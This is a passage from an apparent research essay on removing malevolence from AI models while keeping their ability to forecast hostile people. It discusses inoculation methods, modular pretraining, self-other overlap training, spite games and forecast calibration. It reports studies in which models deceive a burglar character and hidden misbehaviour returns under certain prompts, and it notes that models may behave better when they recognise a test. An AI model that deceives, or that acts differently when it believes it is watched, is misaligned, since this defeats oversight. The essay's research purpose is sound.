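Benign and hazardous knowledge are more closely related in cybersecurity, so Lee and colleagues added retain data from that field. The pretraining data contained 849 hacking documents with marked sentences, 4,173 documents of other security material and 15,272 general documents. For fine-tuning, they added 2,979 benign security questions to the general retain data, and used 2,000 examples each of hazardous answers and refusals. At every level of hazardous accuracy it reached, token inoculation preserved more knowledge of computer security than unlearning or refusal training did. The test questions were multiple choice, though, and a model can answer them well but still be poor at defending a network.

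If a developer marked everything about revenge in this way, the model would refuse the head of security's question about the administrator. As with a forget set for spite, it would make more sense to mark only passages in which the assistant itself acts spitefully. The scoring method would also need to change, because it relies on vocabulary, which seldom reveals a motive.

### Marking a trait

Token inoculation adapts inoculation prompting, in which a developer trains a model on bad examples with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. The model associates the behaviour with the prompt and shows it less without the prompt. But the prompt is ordinary English, so a user can type something similar and bring the behaviour back.

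Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English inoculation prompt with a new token and delete the token before release. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on reckless sports advice and then tested it with the English prompt. The model gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when trained with one of the better English-prompt methods and 0.1% of the time when trained with theirs. They conclude that the token hides the behaviour rather than deleting it, which is roughly what a developer who wants to keep the knowledge would hope for.

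But the method failed on harassment, the tested task closest to malevolence. When a user asked for harassing replies, the Qwen model trained with the token scored 50 out of 100 for harassment, compared with 60 for a model trained without protection and 25 for the English-prompt method. A method that sends harmful updates into separate parameters, which the developer then deletes, reduced the score to 4.

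Hidden traits can also come back by accident. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a mode marked by a special token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice in that mode. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, rising to 51% when the prompt said in ordinary words that the assistant was in "quarantine mode".

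*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring a behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state like its state during training. Similarity in wording predicted the behaviour's return less well. If a developer had used inoculation prompting to hide a model's spite, asking the model to speak as the vengeful administrator might produce such a state, so it would be safer to ask for a forecast in the third person.

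### Keeping the forecaster separate

A developer could instead remove malice from the main agent as thoroughly as possible and let it consult a second model about hostile people. The second model might be fine-tuned on records of what hostile people did, or it might be a base model, since base models predict people's moves in repeated bargaining better than aligned models do. The main agent would send it a description of the administrator and receive probabilities for theft, sabotage and no action.

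Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built something similar inside a single network. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When the model trained on cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity modules always learned from it, but the shared part of the network learned from it only about half the time. Switching off those modules then removed much of what the model knew about the subject.

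Their 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as five separate models trained on differently filtered data, for a fifth of the training cost. The modules also helped when the researchers labelled only half of the data by subject. With its modules off, the model knew as much about the restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. For filtering, the figure was 85%, because unlabelled documents got past the filter. (*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier method for placing knowledge in removable parameters.)

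Roland and colleagues warn that a restricted ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from wanted ones if they overlap heavily, and they don't know how preference training would affect the modules. Both problems matter for spite, because a module for vengeful behaviour would share a lot with ordinary knowledge of anger and humiliation, and preference training on the whole network might also bias the module's forecasts.

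A fully separate model avoids that bias, but the developer has to pay to run it and guard it from theft. A model that can predict what a stalker will do, and hasn't been trained to refuse, could also advise him if it were stolen. Its answers might also influence the main agent. The developer can reduce these risks by giving the separate model no tools and letting it return only numbers for a fixed list of actions. Those numbers could still be misleading, so someone should regularly compare its past forecasts with what happened.

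The main agent also has to believe the forecast. Suppose it puts the chance of sabotage at 10%, the forecaster says 70%, and the agent gives the forecaster's number a weight of w. Its final estimate is

0.10 + 0.60 × w

In the earlier example, shutting down remote access for the weekend was worthwhile if the chance of sabotage was above 25%. The agent would therefore have to give the forecaster a weight of more than 25%. Preference training that made the agent reluctant to think badly of people could also make it discount the forecaster, or never consult it. A fixed rule, such as requesting a forecast whenever someone leaves with their access still open, would at least ensure that the agent consults the forecaster.

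### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

*Self-Other Overlap*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes training a model to represent itself and other agents in similar ways. Deceiving someone usually requires an agent to keep its own view of a situation separate from theirs, so bringing the two closer might make deception harder.

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested this with a story in which the model shares a house with a burglar, Bob. Both want to steal an espresso machine, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks for the room, and the model deceives him if it names the one with a plastic fork. For training, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether "you" or "Bob" planned the theft and would receive the suggestion. They then adjusted the weights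 to reduce

loss = average of (activation for "you" − activation for "Bob")²

at one layer. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.3% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 100% to 9.4% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 100% to 2.7% in a third model with 78 billion parameters. Telling the models to be honest had almost no effect. Scores on a general chat benchmark fell by less than half a point out of 10. However, in a different story about a treasure hunt, the Mistral model still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time.

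The figures also seem to depend on the set-up. In the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, deception by the same Mistral model fell from 95.2% to 15.9%.

The training could make the model stop distinguishing Bob's perspective from its own. To test for this, Carauleanu and colleagues wrote a story in which the model finds an object in one room, and Bob mentions seeing the same kind of object in another. After training, the two smaller models were right every time when asked where Bob thinks the object is, and the largest was right 95.2% of the time.

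This check is weak because both rooms contain the object, so Bob's belief is true, and the story names the room where he saw it. In a standard false-belief test, somebody moves the object while Bob is away, and the model has to predict that he will look in the old place. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that used linear probes on two small models to read out the character's belief in such stories separately from the true state of the world. Running such probes before and after overlap training would show whether the model's representations of the two had merged.

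A security system also has to track desires it doesn't share. The training sentences give "you" and Bob the same goal, so they don't show what happens when the goals differ. If the assistant came to represent the administrator's wishes as its own, it would make the egocentric error that simulation theory predicts and expect him to behave decently. A protected edit would also depend on the separation between speaker and other party that Sofroniew and colleagues found, and overlap training could weaken that separation.

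The burglar story also counts telling a thief where the valuables are as a success, because it offers no option to say nothing. If the administrator asked where the company keeps its offline backups, the assistant should decline to answer, which it could do without lying.

No independent team seems to have replicated the results. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises the method as "primarily intuition-driven" and dependent on finding the right representations of self and other. Further training might also undo the overlap, because a model that confuses other people's goals with its own makes worse predictions.

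### Testing for spite

Developers need to measure the disposition and the knowledge separately, whatever design they choose. The clearest test of spite is whether the model will give up something of its own to hurt someone when it gains nothing. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a test on people that can serve as a template. Participants could spend their own tokens to reduce another person's payment, and each token spent destroyed five of the other person's. Nobody gained anything from this.

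In the spite formula, spending one token is worth −1 − 5a, which is positive only if a is below −0.2. If the price were one token for one, only a model with a below −1 would spend the token. A tester could therefore estimate how spiteful a model is by varying the price.

The tester should run the game with and without provocation, because a provoked model that harms its partner may be punishing unfairness, a disposition a developer might want to keep. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), for example, models could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had just refused to share, the same sacrifice as in the token game. The game also shouldn't have a winner, because a model may harm its opponent to stay ahead. That may be why a Qwen model in *neuralFOMO* (2025) gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move.

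A model can also look spiteful because it has misunderstood the rules. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found that some models paid to punish the most generous members of their group, in some cases in the first round, before anyone had punished the models. A tester can check for confusion by asking the model to state the payoffs before it chooses, and by adding an option that costs the same as punishing but helps the other player. A confused model might choose to help about as often as to harm.

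The test should also detect a model known to be bad. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and the fine-tuned models told more deceptive lies than the originals. Since those traits needn't include spite, the tester should also train a model to make spiteful choices and check that the game detects it.

### Testing the forecasts

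To test forecasts, the tester needs hostile and benign cases that differ only in motive. *DecepEval* (2026), a deception benchmark, similarly pairs neutral cases with versions that add an inducement to deceive. In a forecasting test, one administrator might leave humiliated and another for a better job, both with the same access and the same chance to copy or delete files. The model gives a probability for each action the administrator might take next. Some of the hostile people must do nothing, or a model could score well by always predicting an attack from them.

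Accuracy alone can miss a serious error. If the model's probability for a deletion that happened falls from 90% to 55%, it still counts as a correct prediction. The tester should therefore also check calibration, for example by fitting

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the forecast

Perfect forecasts have α = 0 and β = 1. If training has divided the odds of every hostile act by 7.4, as in the earlier reward tilt example, α is 2 and β is still 1. Adding 2 to the log-odds of every forecast would correct them. If β is close to zero, the forecasts contain almost no information about what happens.

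Refusals need to be counted separately from wrong answers, because otherwise a model that withholds an answer would appear not to know it. The next table lists the expected signs of each fault.

| Check | Lost knowledge | Lowered probability | Withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about past revenge | Wrong or vague | Correct | Correct or refused |
| Forecasts in hostile cases | Unrelated to outcomes | Related to outcomes but too low | Refused or evasive |
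| Same correction to every forecast | Little help | Large improvement | Nothing to correct |
| New wording or a probe of the activations | Still no good forecast | Same low forecast | Good forecast appears |

Real results may be harder to interpret. A β below zero, which would resemble the negative correlation in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, could come from lost knowledge or from training that distorts some situations more than others. The factual questions help distinguish these causes. Roland and colleagues used another method that helps: they fine-tuned the model briefly on a small, fixed sample to see how much ability returned. A quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there.

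### An example with 2,000 cases

Suppose a developer tests a model before and after removing malevolence from it. Each of the four groups contains 500 different cases, so the results are independent.

| Cases | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 390 (78%) | 330 (66%) | −12 points |
| Benign | 400 (80%) | 395 (79%) | −1 point |

The specific loss is the fall on hostile cases minus the fall on benign ones, or 11 points. The uncertainty comes from all four groups:

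standard error = √[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 500] = 0.038

The 95% interval is 11 points plus or minus 1.96 × 3.8, or roughly 4 to 18. The loss is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be quite small or very serious.

Without the benign cases, the developer couldn't tell whether the model had become worse at predicting hostile people or at predicting anyone. If accuracy on benign cases had also fallen by 12 points, there would be no loss specific to hostile people, and the developer should look for general damage. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, recommends this kind of comparison. Under its checklist, researchers should show that an intervention changes the target behaviour more than closely related ones.

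A general benchmark would almost certainly fail to detect a loss in a model's ability to model malicious adversaries. If 1% of its 10,000 questions concerned hostile motives, and accuracy fell by 12 points on those alone, the overall score would fall by 0.12 points. That is smaller than the standard error, which is 0.4 points for a model that gets 80% of the questions right.

The developer still needs to find out which fault caused the loss. Suppose the new model refused 70 of the 500 hostile cases. It would then have been right in 330 of the 430 it answered, or 77%, almost the same as before. That would be strong evidence that withheld answers caused the loss, unless the refused cases were unusually hard.

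Testing the model on the same cases before and after the removal would give a more precise result. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares a model with its fine-tuned version item by item. Suppose that 80 hostile cases went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, while 30 benign cases got worse and 25 got better. The specific loss is still 11 points, but the interval narrows to about 6 to 16, even though the test uses half as many cases.

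### How the test can mislead

Accuracy may fall more on hostile cases only because they are harder. Suppose it falls from 60% to 50% on hostile cases and from 95% to 93% on benign ones. The loss specific to hostile cases appears to be 8 points, but in log-odds the falls are 0.41 and 0.36, so general damage could explain nearly all of the drop on hostile cases. The developer can avoid this problem by choosing groups with similar accuracy before the intervention, as in the example, and by including benign cases with unusual motives.

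The model may also have seen the cases in training. Famous sabotage trials are a poor choice because the model can remember how they ended, both before and after the intervention. If it remembers 40% of the hostile cases, a 12-point loss on the unfamiliar ones will show up as a loss of only about 7 points across all of them. Incidents that happened after the model was trained and new games with paid participants avoid this problem. Invented stories are less useful because their endings show only what the writer thinks people would do.

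A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It might refuse to destroy another player's points in a game with round numbers and an obvious moral, then act differently as an agent at work. It might also give cautious forecasts in hostile cases because it thinks the tester is checking for bias, and that caution would look like a lower estimate of the probability of hostility. The developer could hide the spite test in a routine job, such as sharing out server time, where the agent can give up some of its own quota to reduce someone else's. The forecasts could also be presented as ordinary work requests. For a model with a hidden trait, the developer should also try prompts that resemble its training, since the default prompt may not bring the trait out.

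Human judgment is an unreliable standard for scoring a model's forecasts. Liu and colleagues found that people, like language models, treat others as more rational than they are, so a panel of experts might mark down a correct forecast of pointless revenge. Recorded outcomes are better, but incident reports mostly cover people who did damage and got caught. They seldom include an administrator who left angry and did nothing, so a model calibrated on them would predict far too much sabotage. A fairer sample would follow everyone who left a group of companies in a given year, whether or not they did any damage.
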